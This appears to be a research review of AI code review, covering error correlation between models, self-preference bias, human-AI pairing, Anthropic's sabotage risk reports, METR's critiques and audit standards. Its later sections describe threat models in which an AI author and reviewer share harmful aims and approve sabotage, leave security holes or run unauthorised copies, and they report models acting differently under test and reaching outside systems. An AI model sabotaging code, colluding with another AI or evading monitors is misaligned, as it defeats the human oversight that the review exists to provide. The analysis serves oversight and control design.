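Larger studies of correlated errors have mostly used questions with fixed answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

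A pair of better models can still miss fewer bugs than a pair of weaker ones, even if the better models' misses are more correlated. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of bugs, with a correlation of 0.7 between their misses, would together miss 7.3%, while two independent reviewers that each miss 30% would together miss 9%.

Correlated errors are a particular problem for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it. A vote among AI reviewers on whether a suspected bug is real could fail in the same way. A team could instead keep every finding any reviewer reports, but it would then have to read more false positives.

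Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using models from different families prevents shared errors. They had 15 models judge true and false statements, and in the main comparison they read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The error correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But both models accepted the same false statement about as often in either case. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one way of reading the models' judgments, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another.

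By the formula, correlation produced only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from how often each model was wrong. Kim and colleagues, Gorbett and colleagues and the law study did not test code review, but their results suggest that accuracy matters more than model family when choosing a second reviewer.

### Models judging their own work

A model that reviews its own code change may rate it too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers when they scored several models' work. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers.

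This kind of bias is hard to measure because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answer to a weak rival's may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. Models wrongly preferred their own answers mainly on tasks they had done badly. In code review, a model with this pattern would be most lenient about the changes it got wrong. Having the model reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

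For code, some apparent self-preference is a preference for style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short Python exercises without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one solution included a written description of what the code did, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers made the styles uniform, no significant self-preference remained. A reviewer with this style preference might still be too easy on well-documented code, whoever wrote it.

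The conversation in which a review takes place can matter more than which model does it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write repairs for real software bugs and then rate whether those repairs were correct. Correct repairs scored higher than wrong ones in 99% of comparisons when the model rated its repair in a new conversation, 92% when it did so in the conversation where it had written the repair, and 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in a single response. The ratings of wrong repairs rose the most.

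Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect, and the effect was much weaker when the code in the conversation really came from another model. A company that tests its AI reviewer on a stored set of other people's changes could therefore overestimate how well an agent checks the work it has just finished.

Starting the review in a new session is an easy remedy, and the Claude Code team already does it. It probably makes the reviewer less lenient, but it doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found only a small benefit when Claude Opus 4.6 searched its own work for planted errors. Its F1 score, which combines detection and precision, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the original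 session lowered the score to 21.7%.

### A reviewer from another company

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model that reviews code should be different from the one that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets and either kept or rewrote each solution, without running any code.

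| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

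Only one of the two mixed pairs did better than the models reviewing themselves, which suggests that using a different family was not the main benefit. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's mistakes than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the stronger model on these problems. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did, and it broke 13 correct solutions. Claude produced only ten wrong solutions, too few to rule out a modest benefit. In practice, a reviewer that only comments would do less damage, because the author could reject a bad suggestion.

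Song's experiment is more favourable to mixed pairs. It used ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two new Claude sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude session paired with one GPT-5.4 session found 85 (56.7%).

Two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many errors as one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review combined, 52% compared with 57% on the 29 items where both pairs were available. The mixed pair's gain over two Claude sessions may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so they would both have missed about 54 if their misses were independent. They both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.3.

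For code alone, Claude's review of its own work scored higher than GPT-5.4's, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%, but the comparison covers only ten pieces of code. Song also has no raw output from the Claude reviews to check the records against, and under the automatic scoring, a finding could get credit for pointing to the right line without explaining the error.

CRBugBench, which used real bugs, also found that combining reviews by different models did no better than combining reviews by the same model. A second model family is therefore worth trying if it reviews at least as well as the first. A company can test each candidate on bugs that its current reviewer missed, counting the new catches and the false positives.

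### Missing information and running the code

Some bugs get past every model because none of them has the necessary information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests on five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much business knowledge a reviewer needed. A panel of four models from three families had the same range. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. Claude reviewed that function five times, and each time it raised a concern about how the data was sorted and then declared the code correct.

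If nobody has told the reviewers which method the business requires, adding another reviewer with the same information won't help. A written requirement would help, and so would a person who knows the rule. Without either, two human reviewers could make the same mistake.

The same text can also mislead several reviewers, as the description and code comment in CRBugBench's Selenium example misled every model. Hiding such text might make a reviewer more independent of the author, but the evidence for hiding it is weak. When Song withheld the original request from reviewers, two weaker models scored 2 to 3 points higher and GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. Without a description, a reviewer also can't check whether the change does what its author intended.

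Running the code produces evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the code. If a shop's program charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros that should ship free under the shop's rules, the result is wrong even if every reviewer thought the code was right. But the model still has to choose a useful test, and if it has misunderstood the shipping rule, its test may contain the same misunderstanding.

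It also has to run the program under review rather than its own rewrite, which Farrag's coding agent almost never did. A company can ensure this by having separate software run the tests on the original change and record the results.

Running code may do more to confirm reported bugs than to reveal missed ones. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on plausible but wrong changes, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a change gave a specific input and its output, or a command and its result. An engineer can check that evidence without trusting the model that wrote the review. But when a reviewer accepts a faulty change, there is no bug report to check. Tests written by someone who has seen neither the code nor the review would guard better against shared misunderstandings.

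### People and AI on the same changes

People and AI models learn to program in different ways, so a person and a model might make less correlated errors than two models would. CRBugBench provides some evidence on this. Its open-source bugs were chosen so that human reviewers had caught half of them and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught and 64.2% of those they missed, or 71.9% overall.

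To combine them, Yang and colleagues count a bug as caught if either the people or the model found it. That includes all of the first half and 64.2% of the second:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

If the errors had been independent, the model would also have caught 71.9% of the bugs that people missed, for a combined rate of 50% + 0.5 × 71.9%, or 86%. The actual rate was lower, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. That is below the 0.3 between Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's test, but the two tests used different kinds of errors, so the difference may not be due to pairing a model with people.

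The 82.1% depends heavily on the researchers' decision to use equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The table applies Claude Opus 5's two detection rates to teams whose reviewers catch more or fewer bugs.

| Caught by people alone | Caught by AI alone | Caught by either | Caught by either if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% | 86% |
| 80% | 76.5% | 93% | 95% |

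Yang and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of bugs while building the benchmark, but their search and filtering methods could have produced that balance. Errors in tracing missed bugs to the changes that caused them may also lower the model's score on the second half and exaggerate the correlation. The benchmark omits bugs that nobody noticed, so the true combined rate could be lower than 82.1%.

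People and AI models also differed in the kinds of bugs they caught. People did better than the models on problems that make code harder to maintain (odds ratio 2.7), but worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability problems (0.59).

Some of this difference may come from how the benchmark's bugs were found. A missed bug could enter the benchmark only if somebody later reported and fixed it, and people are more likely to report a crash than awkward code. So the benchmark probably underrepresents minor maintenance problems that reviewers missed, which would make human reviewers look better at catching them than they are. The same selection would make human reviewers look worse at catching severe bugs than they are.

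### When people read the AI's comments first

The combined rate of 82.1% also depends on the assumption that people would find the same bugs if they read the AI's comments first. Of every 100 bugs, Claude Opus 5 found about 72, and people found 10 that it missed. If reading its comments first made people overlook half of those 10, the combined rate would fall from 82% to 77%. If people only checked the AI's findings, the rate could be no higher than 72%.

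In the controlled study of expert developers that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews changed where the developers looked, but the extra problems the developers found were minor, and they felt no more confident. A stronger model might have pointed out more of the severe bugs, but the developers would still have had to find the bugs it missed on their own. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that the detection rates of AI and human review add together when the two are combined.

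Yang and colleagues also describe a field study of 4,335 changes by Cihan and colleagues (2025). Developers acted on many of the AI's comments but complained that some were wrong, unnecessary or irrelevant. Changes took longer to close on average, perhaps because developers wasted time on poor comments or because they fixed real problems. The study counted developers' responses, not missed bugs, so it can't show whether people became less careful about code the AI had not commented on.

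AI may also help by directing reviewers' attention. This may be one reason Vercel's reviewers raised more security concerns about high-risk changes during its trial. The classifier identified a kind of danger but not specific bugs, so reviewers still had to search the code themselves.

A person who reads the AI's findings first is not a fully independent check, because the list draws their attention to certain problems and can make the rest of the code seem fine. They may have time only to decide whether each comment is right, which helps remove false positives but can't uncover a bug that isn't on the list.

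AI reviewers may have the same problem. Song describes an earlier pilot in which one model did the work, a second verified it and a third supervised. The later models confirmed the earlier conclusions when they could see them. The pilot was small and Song doesn't rely on it. People may behave differently, but the risk is similar.

The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted their own. The reviewer can then read the AI's findings and amend the review. This keeps the person's search independent of the AI's, but reviewers will spend time finding and writing up bugs that the AI has already reported, and the code's author will have to wait for them.

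None of these studies directly tested the effect of reading the code before the AI's comments. A company could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to see the AI's comments either from the start or only after their own review. The test would include some correct changes and some with known severe bugs, including several the AI had missed. If people who reviewed first found more of the bugs the AI had missed, the company would know how much more independent the extra time made their reviews. Until then, it makes sense to have people review the code first when a change affects payments, logins or customer data and, for routine changes, to let them start from the AI's comments.

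## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Two AI models from one developer may miss the same bugs, but they may also share harmful aims, in which case the reviewer could recognise a harmful change and approve it anyway. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and does much of the reviewing, so Anthropic has to consider both possibilities. In its risk reports of February and August 2026, the company concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough rather than because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards.

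### A fault that more reviews can't fix

The concern about aims has some experimental support. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in work for an Anthropic research programme, ran simulations of high-stakes jobs in which leading AI models covertly changed code. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often, if ever, this happens in real work.

Repeated review compensates well for a reviewer's limited skill. Suppose an AI reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each harmful change, and an AI author would have to make 20 such changes to do serious damage. If the catches are independent, the reviewer has an 88% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the reviewer shares the author's aims and reports nothing. The chance of a catch falls to 70% (0.8 × 88%), and further reviews by the same model could never raise it above 80%. The 20% is invented,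 and nobody can reliably measure the real figure.

When the same model writes and reviews code, the reviewer may not share the author's fault. In its August report, Anthropic distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, a fault in aims that affects a model's behaviour in a broad range of situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. An AI reviewer in a new session doesn't read the same text as the author did, so the circumstances that triggered the author's fault may be absent. Review by the same model should therefore give some protection against context-dependent faults, but much less against pervasive ones.

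### What Anthropic relied on in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examines *sabotage*, in which an AI model uses its position in an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic's staff used most at the time.

According to the report, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work "with very little human oversight", though this would also depend on the models' aims and how well the company monitored them.

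At the time, a person had to review every change before it entered a shared codebase. Claude reviewed it too, but its findings couldn't block the merge. Monitors built on Claude Opus 4.5 checked a sample of at least 10% of most employees' Claude Code prompts afterwards. Anthropic also relied on staff to report odd behaviour, on software that blocked some risky actions, and on security controls. It didn't think any one measure gave very strong assurance, but it was reasonably confident that together they would expose a model as capable as Opus 4.6 that attempted *many* actions strongly suggestive of sabotage.

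Anthropic also avoided training the model directly to satisfy its monitors or code reviewers. Such training could teach a model what a reviewer accepts instead of what is correct. The separation between training and review wasn't complete, because AI judges with other instructions had scored some of the model's ordinary training tasks.

The February report covers eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, four of which involve Anthropic's own research and code. It also rates how much reassurance each safeguard provides.

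| What the model might do | How often it would have to misbehave | Reassurance from evidence about its aims | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do deliberately poor work throughout safety research | Often | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage a few important pieces of safety research | Seldom | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leave security holes that later models could use | Seldom | Moderate | Moderate |
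| Run an unauthorised copy of itself inside Anthropic | Sometimes | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic didn't rate monitoring as strong for any of the eight. It argued that monitoring could still be enough, because catching a few clear cases would lead it to restrict the model and look for others. This argument is good for harms that take many attempts, but weak for harms that take only one success. Anthropic acknowledged that even one successful launch of an unauthorised copy could have serious consequences.

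Anthropic also admitted that its automatic monitors didn't cover every place where staff used its models, and that it hadn't tested the monitors end to end. It said it had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably people reported bad behaviour, and that it reviewed security-relevant code much more consistently than code for early-stage research.

### More code by Claude, less review by people

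Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was still in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic called the share a "large majority". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet doubled its speed.

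Human review was mandatory for Claude Code in February 2026, but by October some changes could merge without it.

Claude's own review became stricter in that process, since its open findings now block a merge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August likewise lists pull request reviews among its "blocking interventions", which can stop an action before it takes effect, and treats monitoring after the event separately. A review that can block a merge controls accidental bugs better than one that only advises. But review by Claude alone is weaker against sabotage by Claude than February's combination of Claude and a person. Claude Code is only one of Anthropic's codebases, and its riskiest parts still need human approval, but some of the company's work has moved closer to the arrangement that Anthropic considered dangerous in February.

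Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, senior people at the company disagreed about the change.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the eight claims behind the rating. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to pursue a harmful aim without giving themselves away. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Taken together, the claims pointed to a very low risk, and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

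Two of the claims bear directly on AI reviewing AI. Anthropic considers its safeguards *likely* to prevent a catastrophe if a model has context-dependent misalignment, but only *somewhat likely* if it has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It thinks severe misalignment of the second kind is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic is therefore least confident in its safeguards when an AI author and an AI reviewer would probably share the same misalignment.

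Mowshowitz thinks even "somewhat likely" is too generous, because a pervasive fault that nobody knew about would already have escaped detection. He also doubts that context-dependent faults are much less dangerous, since the relevant context could be the model's belief that nobody is testing it. He objects that the August analysis leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, which can also do great harm.

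The August report includes Claude's critique of its risk assessment. One of Claude's concerns, which Mowshowitz shares, was that Anthropic's methods might improve a model's results on alignment tests more than they improve its aims. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. This is mild evidence that Claude will criticise its developer's work when asked, but not that a model with bad aims would do the same.

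### METR agreed with the conclusions but not the arguments

METR published its first review of 2026 in March. It covered the sabotage analysis, which Anthropic had also issued as a separate document. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version, shared a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's tests of the model's aims. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so there could be more. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is less reassuring about Anthropic's own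 code, because the company expects to give its models the most powerful access internally.

In May, METR reviewed a different part of the February report, on the risk that AI might automate research and development. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that this risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports to the contrary suggested that the model couldn't automate this work. An updated version of the review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model.

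METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August report's analysis of misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report.

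It makes sense to trust evidence that a model has limited ability more than evidence about its aims or about safeguards against sabotage. An evaluator can give a model hard tasks and watch it fail. A test of a model's aims is harder to interpret if the model may recognise the test, and there are few real cases of sabotage to test the safeguards on.

But models' lack of ability is only temporarily reassuring. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, which means models scored too well for the tests to show the limits of what they could do. As models improve, safeguards have to provide more of the assurance, and one of those safeguards, human review, is now optional in parts of Claude Code.

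The executive summaries of METR's March and May reviews don't discuss AI code review, and the October finding was about monitoring, so the reviews shouldn't be read as a verdict on AI code review. The monitoring finding is still relevant to it, because in February Anthropic relied on three layers to catch sabotage of its research: employees who notice something odd, automatic monitoring after the event, and review of pull requests. If the automatic monitoring is weaker than it appeared, the company depends more on the other two.

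### What a low revert rate leaves out

Wang calls revert and incident rates "the guardrail" on the Claude Code team's effort to reduce human review. These rates are reasonable measures of ordinary bugs but poor measures of rare, deliberate harm.

Suppose a team merges 2,000 changes a month and reverts 60 of them, or 3%. If someone finds and reverts one deliberately harmful change, the rate rises to 3.05%. Chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about eight reverts in either direction, so nobody would notice one more. If no one finds the harmful change, the rate doesn't move. The rate also counts every revert equally, although one act of sabotage could matter more than the other 60 reverts combined.

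Random checks by people have a similar limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 100,000 is deliberately harmful, people would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen changes, find no sabotage, and be sure they would have recognised it. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate how often common bugs get through. Reviewers looking for sabotage would do better to focus on the code where a harmful change would do the most damage.

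A controlled exercise would be more informative. Authorised staff could submit safe stand-ins for harmful changes and count how many the whole process stopped. Anthropic's security team already tries to get malicious changes past its AI reviewers. Publishing the results would give outsiders a detection rate and the number of trials behind it. Even if the process stopped all 60 stand-ins in an exercise, the true rate could be as low as 94% by the Wilson formula, and the rate for real sabotage could be lower if the stand-ins were easier to spot.

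Such an exercise mostly tests skill, because a reviewer that shares an AI author's aims might still report a change planted by a person. To look for shared aims, Anthropic could have Claude, experts and another developer's model review the same changes, some written by Claude and some by people. If only Claude missed a larger share of the serious problems in Claude's changes than in comparable human ones, Anthropic would have a reason to investigate. The cause might be a shared blind spot rather than shared aims, but either would make Claude a poor sole reviewer of Claude's code.

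### What outside evaluators can see

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published five days later, followed older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic made no redactions to it, and METR said its conclusions didn't change during the company's checks.

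For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The terms of the assessment allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a related assessment published the same day, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

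Readers of such a review can learn that important evidence is missing, but they can't check that evidence themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" companies' safety claims, because the claims aren't standardised and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants the evidence to be public so that the field can develop standards without relying on opaque judgment. This is a strong argument for publishing how Anthropic's AI reviewers perform in controlled exercises, since the results could be published without details that would help an attacker.

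Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. The lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism, but not the points about personal ties or who controls access.

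Outside review can be useful even when the reviewer has no authority. In July, an AI-run search at Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no further cases of similar severity, but it again relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour.

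One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in July and August examining how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they could read the company's codebase, internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They assessed the system as it stood on July 21 and didn't evaluate changes then in progress. They gave their 61-page report to OpenAI's research and security staff and published a separate account. The exercise covered agent monitoring, so it isn't evidence about the quality of OpenAI's code review.

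### Thirty thousand changes a day

The best argument for AI review is that people can't read 30,000 changes a day. Even if they could, they would miss many serious problems, as most volunteers did in Braz and colleagues' security experiment. Wang argues that whether a person has read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. A capable AI reviewer that reads every change may well be a better control against a malicious employee than a busy colleague who approves in a minute or two.

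The evidence for that argument is mostly about accidental bugs. If Claude wrote the change, relying on Claude's approval assumes that Claude's aims are good, which a control against sabotage is partly supposed to test. Anthropic has other evidence about those aims, but METR didn't think it was enough to rule out misalignment confidently. A higher detection rate on CRBugBench wouldn't provide the missing evidence.

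There are too many changes for humans to review them all, but they could still review the most dangerous ones. If Anthropic selected 1% of 30,000 daily changes for a careful half-hour review, the work would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 people working full time. The company would have to select changes partly by fixed rules about which code they touch, because if Claude made the whole selection, it would depend on Claude's aims, which the reviewers are there to check.

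## Audit and security rules that call for a second person

Anthropic can decide which changes people read. Many companies also have to satisfy outside auditors, for example because they take card payments or are listed on a US stock exchange. Of the main rules that apply to code changes, only the top level of SLSA, a voluntary security standard, expressly requires two people to agree to a change. SOC 2, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the payment-card standard PCI DSS leave some room for an AI approver. But auditors also want to stop anyone from altering a product alone, and an AI approver helps with that only if the person making the change can't control the AI.

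### Why auditors separate duties

A clerk who can both add suppliers to a company's books and pay them can invent a supplier and keep the money. Separation of duties means giving those two tasks to different people. The State of Indiana's *Information Technology Controls* describes the danger as an ability to "conceal errors or irregularities" in the course of normal work. Similarly, an engineer who can both write and release an online shop's refund code could send a few cents of every refund to a private account, then alter the report that would reveal it.

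The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) explains that separation of duties reduces fraud because "two people would need to collude" to hide something. Code review gives less protection than that, because an honest colleague can let a fraud through by approving a change without reading it. A human reviewer still makes fraud riskier for the engineer, who can't know how carefully the reviewer will read.

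An auditor checks whether a company's controls satisfy the rule and whether its staff followed those controls. If the company's written policy requires a colleague to approve every change, an AI approval breaks the policy even where the rule would have allowed it. Such a company therefore has to rewrite its policy before it turns on automatic approval.

Auditors usually look for approvals in change tickets, where engineers discuss a change, according to *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. If an approval isn't explicit, the auditor has to interpret the discussion. An AI approver can leave a clearer record than a colleague who wrote "fine by me", but the auditor still has to decide whether the AI had the authority to approve changes.

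### SOC 2

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Business customers often ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The change management criterion requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software, but it doesn't require a person to approve them or read the code.

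The SOC 2 criteria come with *points of focus*, which describe what good controls usually include. The AICPA revised these in 2022. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, interprets the revision as calling for separation of duties so that nobody can "approve or test their own work". But a company can satisfy a criterion without addressing every point of focus, according to another firm, AAFCPAs (2023). Companies also define their own controls under the criteria, and the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) acknowledges that applying the criteria requires judgment. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether to accept an AI approver without either misreading the criteria.

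Companies seem unsure what their auditors will accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of the compliance software company Vanta, a user asks whether anyone has been through an audit with AI-only code review, and how to stop Vanta's automatic approval test from marking every automated merge as a failure. Compliance software can make a common practice feel like a rule.

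### Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors of the larger ones to give their own opinion on those controls. The act has no rule on code review, but the controls cover code when a mistake in it could make the accounts wrong, as with a program that records sales or calculates refunds.

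Companies write their own controls for such code, usually on the assumption that people will approve changes. TIBCO's *IT Controls to Consider*, an example from a software vendor, calls for "authorized personnel" to approve, test and validate each change before it reaches production, the live system that customers use. Many companies also have someone other than the developer put the change into production. Auditors have come to expect these practices, but the act doesn't require them, so a company could propose a different control. It would have to persuade its auditor that the control works, which may be why Meta keeps code under these rules out of RADAR.

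### PCI DSS

PCI DSS applies to companies that handle payment-card data. It is more specific than SOC 2 or Sarbanes-Oxley and treats reviewing a change and approving it as separate steps.

| Requirement | What it covers | Must a person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.3 | Review of custom code for vulnerabilities before release | No, the review may be "manual or automated" |
| 6.2.3.1 | Extra conditions if the review is manual | Yes, a reviewer other than the author, and management |
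| 6.5.1 | Documented approval "by authorized parties" | Not expressly, but the guidance refers to "individuals" |
| 6.5.4 | Separate roles, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production | Not expressly, but the stated purpose is to make fraud require two people |

The PCI standard sets stricter conditions for human code review than for automated review. A human reviewer must know about secure coding, and management must also approve the change. A note in the standard describes the approving manager as someone other than the author or the reviewer, so a manual review seems to need three people. A company that relies only on automated review avoids these conditions. The PCI Security Standards Council probably had conventional scanning tools in mind, but its wording doesn't exclude a language model.

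Some advice is stricter than the standard's current text. In *Code Reviews*, updated in November 2026, SecurityMetrics tells companies that someone other than the author must review custom code, whether "manually or automatically". The current version of the standard applies that condition only to manual review. The article also cites a requirement number that the standard no longer uses for code review. An assessor who reads the rule the same way might ask for an independent reviewer whom the standard doesn't require.

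Approval is harder to automate than review. The guidance on requirement 6.5.1 describes approval as confirming that a change is legitimate and that the organisation wants it, and recommends approvers who have sufficient authority and the knowledge to understand the change's effects. An AI reviewer may find more vulnerabilities than a manager, but it has no authority to approve changes unless the organisation grants it.

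### SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) helps people who use software check how its producer made it. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for managing code. The first requires a version control system, and the second requires a reliable history of changes. At the third, software enforces whatever rules the company has chosen. The fourth requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to each change before it enters a protected branch, such as the main version of the code.

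SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes. Two trusted persons, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree to the final version of a change. An edit made after approval therefore needs another review.

The standard makes an exception that lets a company allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two reviewers. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates software libraries, and programs that move code between repositories. The robot must work in "explicitly defined contexts", and no single person may be able to alter its code or identity. An AI agent that only updated library versions might qualify. An agent allowed to merge anything it considered low-risk would fit the definition poorly, because the limits of its authority would depend on its own judgment. If companies could use the exception that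 broadly, the fourth level would offer little protection.

A company that wants AI approval can still claim the third level if it documents the AI check as one of its own controls and keeps evidence that the check was always on. Customers can then see that the company has not promised two-person review and decide whether that is good enough.

### What the 2026 guidance says about AI approvers

COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes the framework that most US companies use to design their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies that framework to generative AI. The guidance is advisory, and none of its worked examples involves an AI approving code.

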